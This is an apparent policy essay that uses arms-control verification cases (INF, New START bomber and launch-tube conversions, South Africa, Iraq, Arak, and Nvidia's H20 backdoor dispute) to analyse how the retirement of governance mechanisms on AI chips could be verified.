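Nitze told the same audience that the treaty then under negotiation on long-range missiles would need more monitoring, because it would limit their numbers rather than ban them. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one has learned almost nothing. To prove a breach, the inspector has to account for all the missiles at about the same time, because the owner could otherwise move them between sites so that some are counted twice or missed. Under the INF Treaty's ban, a single live SS-20 anywhere after June 1991 would have been a violation. A flight test, a training exercise or a working SS-20 base would also have been a violation, which gave satellites more to look for.

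This advantage had limits. The Soviets could keep making the SS-25, a similar missile, so the Americans had to check every missile leaving Votkinsk even though there were supposed to be no SS-20s.

### How the treaty ended

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, in 2001. American intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the director of national intelligence said in 2018 that Russia had disguised the missile's range by testing it in two ways. It fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less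 than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile of the banned range.

Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was under 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister and explained that the 9M729 was longer than an older, legal missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing among other things that nobody could learn a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, then withdrew from the treaty, which lapsed on 2 August 2019. The American case concerned a newly designed weapon and did not depend on any claim that the Soviets had faked the destruction of the old ones.

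### What carries over to chips

Crushing AI chips in front of inspectors would be as convincing as burning a Pershing II. But the missile's owner had agreed to give up the missile, whereas a chip's owner wants to keep using the chip without the governance mechanism. Lajoie's team could walk back to the test site and see that the SS-20 no longer existed, but an inspector examining a chip whose mechanism had been switched off would find the same package and the same circuits as before.

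Cheating would also have taken more work with missiles than with chips. To fake the destruction of an SS-20, the Soviets would have had to build a dummy of the right size that could get past people who had measured the real missile, and then blow it up. They would have needed another dummy for every missile they wanted to keep, so each witnessed explosion was new evidence. With chips, one compromised root of trust could fake any number of reports.

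The rule about assembly joints applies quite directly to chips. Deleting a location check with a software update is like taking the launcher apart at a joint, while setting a fuse that the chip's permanent start-up code reads is closer to sawing through the beam.

The vendor's signing keys are comparable to the warheads and guidance sets. A kept warhead was of limited use once its missile was destroyed, but a retired chip stays in service and may still accept updates signed with a key the vendor kept.

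A chip factory would be harder to monitor than Votkinsk. American inspectors could work from outside the plant because a banned missile had a different shape from a permitted one. A chip with a hidden control can have the same size and weight as a chip without one, so inspectors at the gate would learn very little. They would need to examine the design and the finished silicon, which would take more access than the Americans had at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union never let them inside the plant.

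Retiring a mechanism on every chip would have some of the advantages of a ban, since one chip still enforcing the old rules would disprove the claim that the mechanism had been retired. But a chip stored in a warehouse might have missed the update without anyone cheating. The INF Treaty gave both sides three years to eliminate their missiles, and a retirement agreement could set a date after which any working mechanism counts as a breach. The agreement would also have to ban any mechanism with the same function, whatever its design, and outsiders would need the right to inspect new models for as long as the vendor keeps making them.

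## Bombers and launch tubes converted under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, is a closer model for retiring a chip governance mechanism than the INF Treaty, because it let each country keep a weapon in service after disabling its nuclear capability. The United States did this to 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52 bombers. Russia complained that it could not confirm the result, and the two governments had not settled the dispute when the treaty expired in February 2026.

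The treaty limited each side to 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers, including those out of use. It took effect in February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to meet its limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Empty launch tubes counted toward the 800, so leaving tubes empty did not help the Americans meet that limit. But they did not want to scrap whole submarines to remove a few tubes, or scrap bombers that could still drop conventional bombs.

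### What the treaty accepted as a conversion

The treaty's Protocol, an annex of procedures, required a country converting a launch tube or bomber to make it "incapable" of using nuclear arms, in a way that let the other side confirm the result. The country could then use the item for anything the treaty did not forbid. *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, notes that this gave both sides considerable flexibility.

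For a submarine tube, the country could choose any one of three methods:

- make the tube too short or too narrow for the smallest submarine missile the country deployed, for instance by pouring in some concrete
- remove critical parts, such as the gas generators that push the missile out of the tube
- use a method of its own that left the tube unable to launch a missile

The treaty had a similar list for bombers, with two set procedures and the option of developing another. The rules were loose, apparently because Russia had found the procedures in the previous treaty, START, too expensive.

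The rules for elimination were much stricter. To eliminate a bomber, a country had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. The INF Treaty had a similar rule for launchers. The bomber's pieces then had to lie in the open for 60 days so that satellites could photograph them. Satellite photographs can't show that a switch has been removed from inside a bomber, so a converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for 30 days, where foreign inspectors could look inside. A submarine with converted tubes also had to be available at its base for 30 days. The treaty kept inspectors out of shipyards, where neither navy thought it could protect its secrets, so they would not have seen any conversion work done there.

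If one side thought a conversion method was ambiguous or did not achieve its purpose, the other side had to demonstrate the method. According to *New START ABA*, the demonstration could consist of drawings and photographs shown to the treaty's joint commission, and the converting country could continue work in the meantime. The converting country also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type on site. The treaty did not require the demonstration or the exhibition to convince anyone, and it named no third party to settle disagreements.

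### What the Americans removed

Each of the 14 Ohio-class submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles was built with 24 launch tubes. The Navy removed the gas generators from four tubes on every boat and bolted the tube covers shut. The generators produce the gas that pushes a Trident out of the submarine before its engine lights, so a converted tube could not launch a missile, although it was still the right size to hold one.

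The changes to the B-52H, the only B-52 model still flying, were smaller. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 letter from Russia to the United States, later published by The Wall Street Journal, that lists them. Technicians removed an interconnection box and the code enabling switch, which the crew needs to unlock a nuclear weapon. They fitted a plate where the switch had been, removed some cable connectors and capped the loose wiring.

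Russia counted 41 converted B-52Hs, while American accounts usually give 30. The lower figure covers only aircraft in service. Thirty of those 76 became conventional-only, and 46 kept their nuclear role. The other 11 in Russia's count were most likely B-52Hs in long-term storage in Arizona. Stored bombers still counted towards the treaty's limit of 800 until they were converted or cut up. This made sense because they can return to service, as at least one stored B-52H has done after the Air Force rebuilt it.

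Russian inspectors could check that the parts were missing, but they would not have learned much about what happened to them afterwards, because the conversion procedures did not require the parts to be destroyed. This reversed the INF arrangement, in which the owner destroyed the missile and kept its small, valuable components. Under New START, the owner kept the large object, which would be hard to hide or replace, and removed a few small parts that it could store or make again.

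TWZ also reports that nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, visible in a good photograph. But the antennas are not among the parts on the Russian list. Technicians could presumably refit the switch and leave the antennas off, so the Air Force controls whether a nuclear-capable bomber has them.

### Russia's objection and the American reply

Both countries had to meet the limits by 5 February 2018. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers that day. Russia replied that the United States had reached this figure partly by converting Trident tubes and B-52H bombers in a way that left Russia unable to confirm they were incapable of nuclear use. It later listed 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four training silos that the United States had stopped declaring. Including them would have raised the American total to 901.

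Russia's main objection was that the Navy could reverse the work on the tubes. The United States apparently did not deny this, but answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes were still disabled.

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, looked into the dispute in spring 2018 and at first thought Russia probably had a point. He reasoned that if the Navy could put the gas generator back and unbolt the cover, the tube was just an empty launcher and should count. He suggested that the Americans pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. On 18 April he corrected himself after going back to the Protocol's list of methods, which allowed a country to either pour concrete or remove the gas generators. He concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he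 had thought, though he still saw some merit in it. He was less concerned about the bombers, because he thought no bomber conversion could be truly irreversible and that both sides understood this.

The Americans had the better argument on the treaty's text. The Navy used a method that the Protocol listed by name, and the treaty had a separate, stricter category for weapons that a country meant to give up permanently. But the other side also had to be able to confirm the result, which was hard when the result could change. An inspector could confirm that a tube held no gas generator that day, but not that it would still hold none a year later.

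The dispute over the training silos was about names. The United States had reported them as training launchers under the old START treaty. Under New START it called them "training silos" and left them out, on the grounds that a replica that could not launch a missile was not a "full-scale" launcher. Podvig largely agreed, although he thought the Americans owed Russia an explanation for the change. A chip vendor could similarly move a location check into a diagnostics feature and then truthfully announce that its "location verification" product no longer existed.

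### When the inspections stopped

In 2017 the two governments considered issuing a joint statement on their disagreement but did not issue one. A Russian foreign ministry official said the following year that Russia would discuss extending the treaty only once the United States fully complied again. Russia agreed to a five-year extension anyway in February 2021. TWZ reports that it is unclear whether the United States had by then done anything more to the B-52s to satisfy Russia.

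The American reply had relied on Russia's right to return and inspect. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States could still argue that its conversions were lawful, but by then Russian officers had not inspected an American submarine or bomber base under the treaty for almost three years.

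Without new inspections, confidence that a reversible change is still in place should fall over time. Suppose an analyst in Moscow was 95% sure at the last inspection that a particular bomber was still disabled, and believed there was a 10% chance each year that the Americans would secretly refit it. After six years without another inspection, the analyst would be only about 50% sure. If refitting were so expensive that the yearly chance was 1%, the analyst would still be about 89% sure. These percentages are made up to illustrate why the cost of reversal matters more the longer outsiders go without an inspection.

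Russia also had other evidence. The American military discusses its bombers in budget hearings and trade magazines, so a programme to refit thirty of them would have been hard to keep secret. Such a programme would be much easier to hide in a country whose legislature and press do not question the military.

### Plans to reverse the conversions

In 2024, well before the treaty ended, the armed services committees of both houses of Congress proposed restoring nuclear capability to the conventional-only B-52s, starting within a month of the limits lifting. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the Air Force's estimate of about $4.5 million for roughly 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy" and expected to fit it into planned depot maintenance and finish by 2029.

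Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, disagreed, saying it would cost a great deal and the Pentagon did not want to do it. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank attached to the Air & Space Forces Association, thought restoration would not be very difficult because the wiring was probably still in place. Congress authorised the Air Force to convert the bombers back but did not require it to.

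Eight months before the treaty ended, the commander of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, was asked about extra nuclear capacity and said the command was ready if directed (*Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025).

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, as Gebara (2026) told a House subcommittee in April. Shortly after the treaty expired, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. It would not comment on how its forces were arranged, so its reply did not show whether that change had already begun.

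There is little evidence about what has happened since. In April, Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, gave senators a detailed account of the B-52's new engines, radar and simulators but did not mention restoring nuclear equipment. In September, Sputnik Brasil's *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos* (2026), citing an unnamed American military magazine, reported that the command had announced a return to full nuclear capability for the B-52, 46 of whose 76 aircraft were nuclear-capable under the treaty. Sputnik is Russian state media, and even its report describes only an intention. As of early December 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have announced that any converted bomber has regained its nuclear role.

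Davis's testimony suggests that limited maintenance capacity, rather than the switch, would delay the work. Only 53% of B-52s were available to fly, a ten-year high. The depot already had more aircraft in maintenance than the command could spare, and crews had spent 13,800 hours in a single year stripping parts from one bomber to repair another. Any nuclear refit would compete for the same hangars and mechanics.

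Restoring a submarine tube would cost more than restoring a bomber. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* allocates the extra money that Congress voted in July 2025, including $10.8 billion for nuclear forces that the Pentagon can commit until September 2029. The plan puts $122 million towards converting the tubes, $62 million of which the Pentagon could not use before March 2026, the month after the treaty expired. If the $122 million covers all 56 tubes, it comes to about $2.2 million a tube, some 15 times the price of restoring a bomber.

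Reopened tubes would also need missiles. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, explained in April that building more of the current Trident missiles is not practical, because some of their parts are obsolete and the industry that made them has shrunk. Until a replacement reaches submarines in 2039, missiles for reopened tubes would have to come from the existing stock. By then, new submarines with 16 tubes each will be taking over from the Ohio class. The head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes per Ohio-class boat in March, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026), and the Navy does not appear to have announced a reopened tube since.

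### Reversal cost as a measure of permanence

Under New START, a weapon that an accident had "disabled beyond repair" left the count as though its owner had eliminated it. *New START ABA* explains that this included cases where the cost made repair impractical. The cost of repair also works as a test for deliberate changes. A retirement is as permanent as destruction if restoring the function costs about as much as buying a new item, but closer to switching the item off if it costs a tiny fraction of that.

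By this test the B-52 conversions were not very permanent. The Air Force's figure of $150,000 is well under a thousandth of the price of a new nuclear bomber, which is several hundred million dollars. The figure presumably leaves out crews, weapons and storage, and Smith may have had some of these costs in mind. But the Air Force was already paying for them, because 46 other B-52s had kept their nuclear role.

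For the same reason, a partial retirement is easier to undo than a complete one. A vendor that removes a location check from chips sold in one country but keeps it on chips sold elsewhere still has the servers, code and signing key, and the engineers who understand them. Restoring the check would take longer if the vendor had ended it everywhere and dismissed the team.

The cost for each item can also mislead, because it matters whether the owner has to pay it again for every item.

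| Retired item | What restoring it takes | Cost per item | Can one action restore them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted B-52H | Refitting the switch, box and connectors | About $150,000 | No |
| Converted Trident tube | Refitting the gas generator, unbolting the cover and finding a missile | About $2.2 million, without the missile | No |
| Chip whose location check a software update deleted | Signing and sending another update | Falls as the number of chips grows | Yes, for every chip that accepts updates |
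| Chip with a set fuse that its permanent start-up code checks | Replacing the chip, or altering its circuits | Up to the price of a new chip | No |

Suppose the engineers' time to write, test and sign an update restoring a deleted location check cost $1 million. That would be $100 per chip for 10,000 chips, or $1 per chip for a million. The cost of refitting each bomber does not fall with numbers in this way, since mechanics have to open every aircraft.

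The speed of reversal also matters. The Air Force expected to need about three years to refit 30 bombers, so inspectors who came every six months could have missed about five refitted aircraft, which would hardly have changed the nuclear balance. A vendor could push an update restoring the control to most of its connected chips overnight, and an outsider checking every six months might not find out for almost half a year.

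If an update can reverse the retirement, outsiders need to check far more often than arms inspectors did. Outsiders who accept the root of trust can easily repeat attestation every hour. If outsiders could trust a fuse to make the retirement permanent, they would need to check each chip only once.

### The right to keep looking

New START's inspection rights ended with the treaty, along with the limits they served. This would be a bigger problem for a chip agreement. Two governments that had capped each other's training runs would probably retire the mechanism when they dropped the cap, and any inspection rights in the same agreement would lapse just as outsiders began to need them. The retirement would need separate inspection rights that continued for some years after the cap ended, as the INF inspections did for a decade after the last missile was eliminated.

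A chip agreement could also avoid the argument over the word "confirm" by stating whether retirement has to be irreversible and listing the acceptable methods for each chip design before anyone uses them. It could name someone other than the vendor to judge a demonstration that outsiders reject. It might work better to require the vendor to set the fuse if outsiders are not satisfied with a software deletion after, say, 90 days. Russia had no such remedy for its complaints.

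Russia could not prevent the United States from refitting bombers on American bases, but a chip owner can refuse every update after the retirement, or have its own engineers inspect each one before installing it. Most owners who refused would probably accept updates eventually to get the security fixes. A rival government worried about chips in a foreign data centre can do neither, so it depends on inspection as much as Russia did.

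## Weapons declared gone: South Africa, Iraq and Iran's Arak reactor

Russia could count American B-52s by satellite, so it had no doubt how many the United States owned. Confirming a retirement is harder when outsiders cannot count the items independently, because inspectors can check every item on a country's list and still not know whether the list is complete.

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons in secret and told inspectors afterwards. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account within six months of hearing it. They investigated Iraq's for more than a decade and never accepted it, although its central claim turned out to be true. Iran let inspectors confirm that it had disabled a reactor core, but its nuclear chief later said that Iran had kept spare parts the inspectors did not know about.

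### Reconstructing South Africa's bombs

South Africa completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989 and had made the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered engineers to dismantle them so that the country could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons. When South Africa joined on 10 July 1991, Armscor, the state arms company, was still melting down the bombs' highly enriched uranium and returning it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. Armscor finished on 6 September, ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect.

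From then on South Africa had to declare all its nuclear material, but not what it had once used the material for. The inventory it submitted that October did not mention a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. A year later an IAEA team reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. A complete inventory of the uranium could still leave outsiders unaware of the bombs, which de Klerk disclosed to parliament in March 1993, six months after the IAEA team's report.

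Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235 and a large amount with little of it, but does not create or destroy any. The uranium-235 that enters the plant should therefore equal the uranium-235 that leaves, plus losses. The team had noticed that these amounts did not match at the pilot plant that had made the bomb uranium. Either the old records were poor or somebody had kept some enriched uranium.

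According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team made four more visits, questioned the plant's staff and examined thousands of operating records. Some of the uranium had been lost in chemical reactions peculiar to that plant, and the remaining mismatch was no larger than the team would expect from old records. The team also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result matched the declared amount. It audited the transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor and concluded that all the bomb uranium had come back.

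Inspectors also compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks kept during construction and the handwritten lists made during dismantling. They visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. In July 1993 they watched workers fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. Both sides had agreed that a shaft would count as useless once restoring it was harder or more expensive than building a new one, which is an example of the reversal-cost test.

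The IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, and it had no indication that sensitive parts survived, but it did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, or how engineers had taken apart the first device. A mismatch at a second, larger plant that made low-enriched uranium was still unresolved. These gaps mattered less than a gap in the bomb uranium would have, since none of these materials can fuel a bomb without further enrichment. A year after the announcement, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, still had some unanswered questions (*South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons*, 1994).

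South Africa had also destroyed a great deal of evidence. On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's technical documents, and they finished the day before his speech. The IAEA team did not treat this as a sign of bad faith. It even recommended destroying the remaining drawings and parts that could reveal the bomb's design, and keeping the archive records for only three more months. The team did not need the design documents because it had the uranium records.

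### Iraq destroys its weapons and its records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq then had to destroy them under the supervision of a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq declared some of these weapons but, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

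In March 1992 Iraq admitted holding weapons back, but said it had destroyed them the previous summer. It had not invited inspectors, and it said it had destroyed many of the records too. UNSCOM's staff had expected to spend perhaps a year supervising demolitions. Instead they had to work out what Iraqi soldiers had blown up, melted or buried in the desert.

The inspectors had most success with the Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, because the supplier gave them delivery records and engine serial numbers. Iraq had imported 819. Its records, partly confirmed by other sources, showed that it had used 686 in wars, training and tests. UNSCOM had watched 48 being destroyed, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the other 85. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) reports that inspectors dug up the wreckage in 1996 and 1997 and identified engines from 83 of the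 85. This was strong evidence because Iraq could not make these engines without foreign parts, and faking the wreckage would have meant destroying 83 real ones.

The evidence was much weaker for the parts Iraq had collected to build its own engines. Iraq said it had melted about 77 tonnes of them in foundries, and it showed inspectors 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. Only 24 contained traces of missile parts. The foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time, so Iraq could have produced ingots of the right weight without destroying the parts.

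Iraq denied producing any biological warfare agents until July 1995. After inspectors pressed it about large, unexplained imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, it admitted making the agents in bulk but still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents.

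Inspectors realised that they had already handled evidence of Iraq's biological weapons without recognising it. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) recounts that in October 1991 they had supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, without understanding the black stripes and unusual inner coating on some of them. In 1992 they had counted fragments of biological warheads as chemical ones.

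### Digging up the evidence

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and a year later the Security Council replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors could not enter Iraq until late 2002, when they continued the digging. In February 2003 Iraqi workers reopened the pits at a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed the 157 biological bombs. UNSCOM had already verified 24 there. The new excavation produced eight intact bombs and parts of 96 more, bringing the total to 128. UNMOVIC (2004) reports that samples from two of the intact bombs contained fragments of anthrax DNA and traces of the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the bacteria. The inspectors had to leave in March, just before the American-led invasion, with 29 bombs still unaccounted for.

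Laboratory tests were better at exposing false statements than at establishing quantities. In 1998 one laboratory found traces of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said had never contained any. Iraq disputed this, so UNSCOM sent samples from other fragments to three laboratories. All three found a chemical used for decontamination, but only one found a possible trace of nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX. Even a clear positive result would not have shown how many warheads Iraq had filled. Inspectors had first examined fragments of these warheads in 1992, and UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) concluded that they should have taken samples much earlier.

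UNSCOM's and UNMOVIC's figures show how much the result varied with the kind of evidence available.

| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors confirmed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud-type missiles | 85 destroyed in secret | Engine remains from 83 | 2 missiles |
| Iraqi-built missiles | 7 destroyed in secret | No remains found | 7 missiles |
| Warheads for chemical or biological agents | 45 destroyed in secret | Remains of 43 to 45 | What some had held, and when Iraq destroyed them |
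| Conventional missile warheads | 165 destroyed in secret | Remains of most | About 50 |
| Missile propellant | 544 tonnes destroyed in secret | No supporting records | All 544 tonnes |
| Biological bombs | 157 destroyed in secret | Remains of 128 | 29 bombs |
| Mustard gas shells | 550 lost after the war | None found | 550 shells |

Inspectors worried that the mustard shells might still be usable. At a former chemical weapons store, UNSCOM found a dozen other shells whose mustard was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years. UNSCOM also could not account for some 16,000 unfilled munitions and about 4,000 tons of chemical ingredients, according to the British Iraq Inquiry. In early March 2003 UNMOVIC (2003) grouped the unresolved questions into 29 clusters in a 173-page working document.

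### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent a large team of weapons specialists, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the missing weapons. They could question captured officials and visit any site. The group concluded in its final report (CIA, 2004) that Iraq had indeed destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons since. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening chapter of the report's key findings, judges that Saddam meant to rebuild such weapons once sanctions ended. The group found no evidence that he had kept any Scud-type missiles.

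Some doubts remained even then. The group found a few old chemical munitions, and Iraq had too many conventional ones for anyone to examine them all. One former official suggested that Iraq had kept about 500 of the mustard shells, while others insisted it had destroyed them. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq's destruction of its records had left a "residue of uncertainty" in the overall results.

The Iraq Survey Group also found signs that Iraq's figures had kept changing because officials had put together their account of the secret destruction from eyewitnesses' memories, without matching serial numbers. An honest official working that way would make mistakes that looked like lies to an inspector. Gaps in a country's account are poor evidence of cheating, because a careless but honest country also leaves them.

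### Why inspectors believed one and not the other

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to check. South Africa let the IAEA go wherever it asked. But it had also hidden its bombs for years and destroyed its technical documents, so its openness only partly explains why its claim to have disarmed was believed. In Iraq, an UNSCOM inspector found a document in July 1998 suggesting that the country had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away and refused to return it.

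Iraq's earlier lies also made new evidence less persuasive. If buried fragments had a likelihood ratio of 10, an inspector who began at even odds would become about 91% confident that the weapons had been destroyed. An inspector who had caught the country lying, and so began at 10%, would become only about 53% confident.

Iraq's account was also harder to prove than South Africa's, regardless of how honest Iraq was. All of South Africa's bomb uranium had come from one plant, and South Africa had never used a bomb. Iraq had filled about 130,000 chemical munitions over a decade and said it had fired or dropped more than 101,000 of them, often without records. A 5% error in the number used would be about 5,000 munitions, nine times the number of missing mustard shells. Biological weapons were even harder to account for, because anyone with a single vial of bacteria can grow more.

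In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had none. UNSCOM reasonably refused because Iraq controlled the information. But nobody had said what evidence would be enough, so Iraq had no way to bring the inspections to an end. UNMOVIC later warned that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections."

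### The spare tubes at Arak

Iran was building a heavy-water reactor near Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers to remove the calandria, the vessel at the centre of the reactor that holds the fuel tubes, and to fill its openings with concrete. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done this.

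Three years later, in January 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had quietly bought a second set of the tubes. He said he had not told the other parties because they would have wanted those filled with concrete too. The IAEA does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the second set exists, and Salehi had a reason to exaggerate, since Iranian hardliners accused him of giving the reactor away.

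Even if the spare tubes exist, Iran would have needed a new reactor vessel to put them in, and the deal committed it to rebuilding Arak to a design that would produce far less plutonium. Iran had not finished the rebuild when Israel bombed the site on 19 June 2025. The IAEA reported that the reactor contained no nuclear material. As far as is publicly known, Iran never used the spare tubes.

The concrete was real, and inspectors confirmed it without being deceived. But it was meant to make a return to the old design slow and expensive, and every part Iran already had in storage reduced the delay. The deal's provisions on Arak covered the existing vessel and apparently did not require a list of spare parts.

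### Retiring a chip mechanism without witnesses

Suppose a vendor deletes the location check from its chips in 2029 and tells foreign governments in 2031. Their engineers can inspect the chips they have, but they cannot find out whether the vendor used the check in the meantime or missed some chips. Iraq's explosions at least left engine fragments in the sand, whereas overwriting firmware may leave no trace of the old version.

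This may be enough for an owner who cares only about its own chips today. A rival government may also need to know that nobody switched the mechanism off early, and a chip without the mechanism doesn't show when it was removed. To establish the date, witnesses would have to be present at the time, or the chips would have to send signed reports to outsiders before and after the change.

The vendor would therefore need to keep records from the first chip onwards, including at least each chip's serial number, the fingerprint of every firmware version and the date each chip installed it. Outsiders should receive copies as the vendor makes them, because the vendor could easily forge a complete history once a dispute had begun. Records from other companies would be even better evidence. The Soviet delivery list helped UNSCOM because Iraq had not written it, and the chip factory, the packaging company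 and the customers could each supply a list that the vendor had not written. These sources would have to be independent of the vendor in practice, though, and a government able to pressure the vendor might be able to pressure them too.

Outsiders could also check a vendor's list of chips against factory records, much as the IAEA did for uranium. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers. If a factory processed 1,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, and 80% of the chips worked, the vendor should account for 48,000. If outsiders knew the working share only to within two percentage points, that figure could be wrong by 1,200 in either direction. Checking the listed chips more carefully would not reduce this uncertainty, so a rival who feared a few hundred hidden chips would need better factory records.

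A vendor will not want to hand over everything, and South Africa's example suggests it may not have to. The IAEA was satisfied with records of the uranium and accepted the destruction of the bomb designs. A government that wants to count chips needs their serial numbers but not their circuit diagrams. An owner looking for a hidden control does need the diagrams, because a list of serial numbers cannot rule out a second mechanism inside the chip.

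An undeclared second mechanism would be the equivalent of Salehi's tubes. Inspectors might watch a technician set the fuse that disables the declared mechanism, but the chip might contain another circuit that could do the same job, or accept a second signing key that the vendor had kept. A retirement agreement should therefore require the vendor to declare every key, circuit and firmware version that could restore the function, along with any unsold chips, much as the INF parties exchanged lists of missiles and launchers before destroying any. The witnesses would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise what they were looking at, which the inspectors who overlooked the striped bombs lacked.

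The first list that a country or vendor submits will contain mistakes. Iraq's corrections made inspectors trust it less, which gave it little reason to volunteer more of them. An agreement could give the vendor a fixed period, perhaps six months, to add forgotten chips or keys without penalty, and treat anything found later as a breach. It should also state how many missing chips the parties will tolerate, so that an honest vendor with imperfect records can still complete verification.

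## Proving that a product has no hidden control: Nvidia in China and Huawei in Britain

Even if witnesses watch a vendor remove a declared mechanism, an owner may fear that the chip has an undeclared one. China and Britain have each asked a foreign vendor to show that its equipment had no hidden control. China asked Nvidia in 2025, and Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had one. Britain asked Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, and spent a decade examining the company's source code, the human-readable form of its software.

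### China's question about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could sell in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

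The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion, both quoted by TRT World (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, a reference to the bill that became the Chip Security Act. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". "Mature" could mean that the H20 already contained a working switch, or only that Nvidia knew how to build one. The translation in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) is no clearer. In the published extracts, the regulator did not mention a test on an H20, any code or a suspicious signal.

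Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain itself and submit "relevant proof materials". The regulator does not seem to have told the public what material would be enough. Iraq had also faced an unclear standard of proof with UNSCOM.

### Nvidia's answer

A spokesperson immediately denied that Nvidia's chips had backdoors that would let anyone remotely access or control them. A few days later the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, and he spent most of the post explaining why they should not.

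Reber argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure, because a hacker who learned to use it could disable every chip that had it. Reber's example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze described the best known, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is better evidence that such controls fail to work as intended than that hackers can take them over, though both are reasons not to build one.

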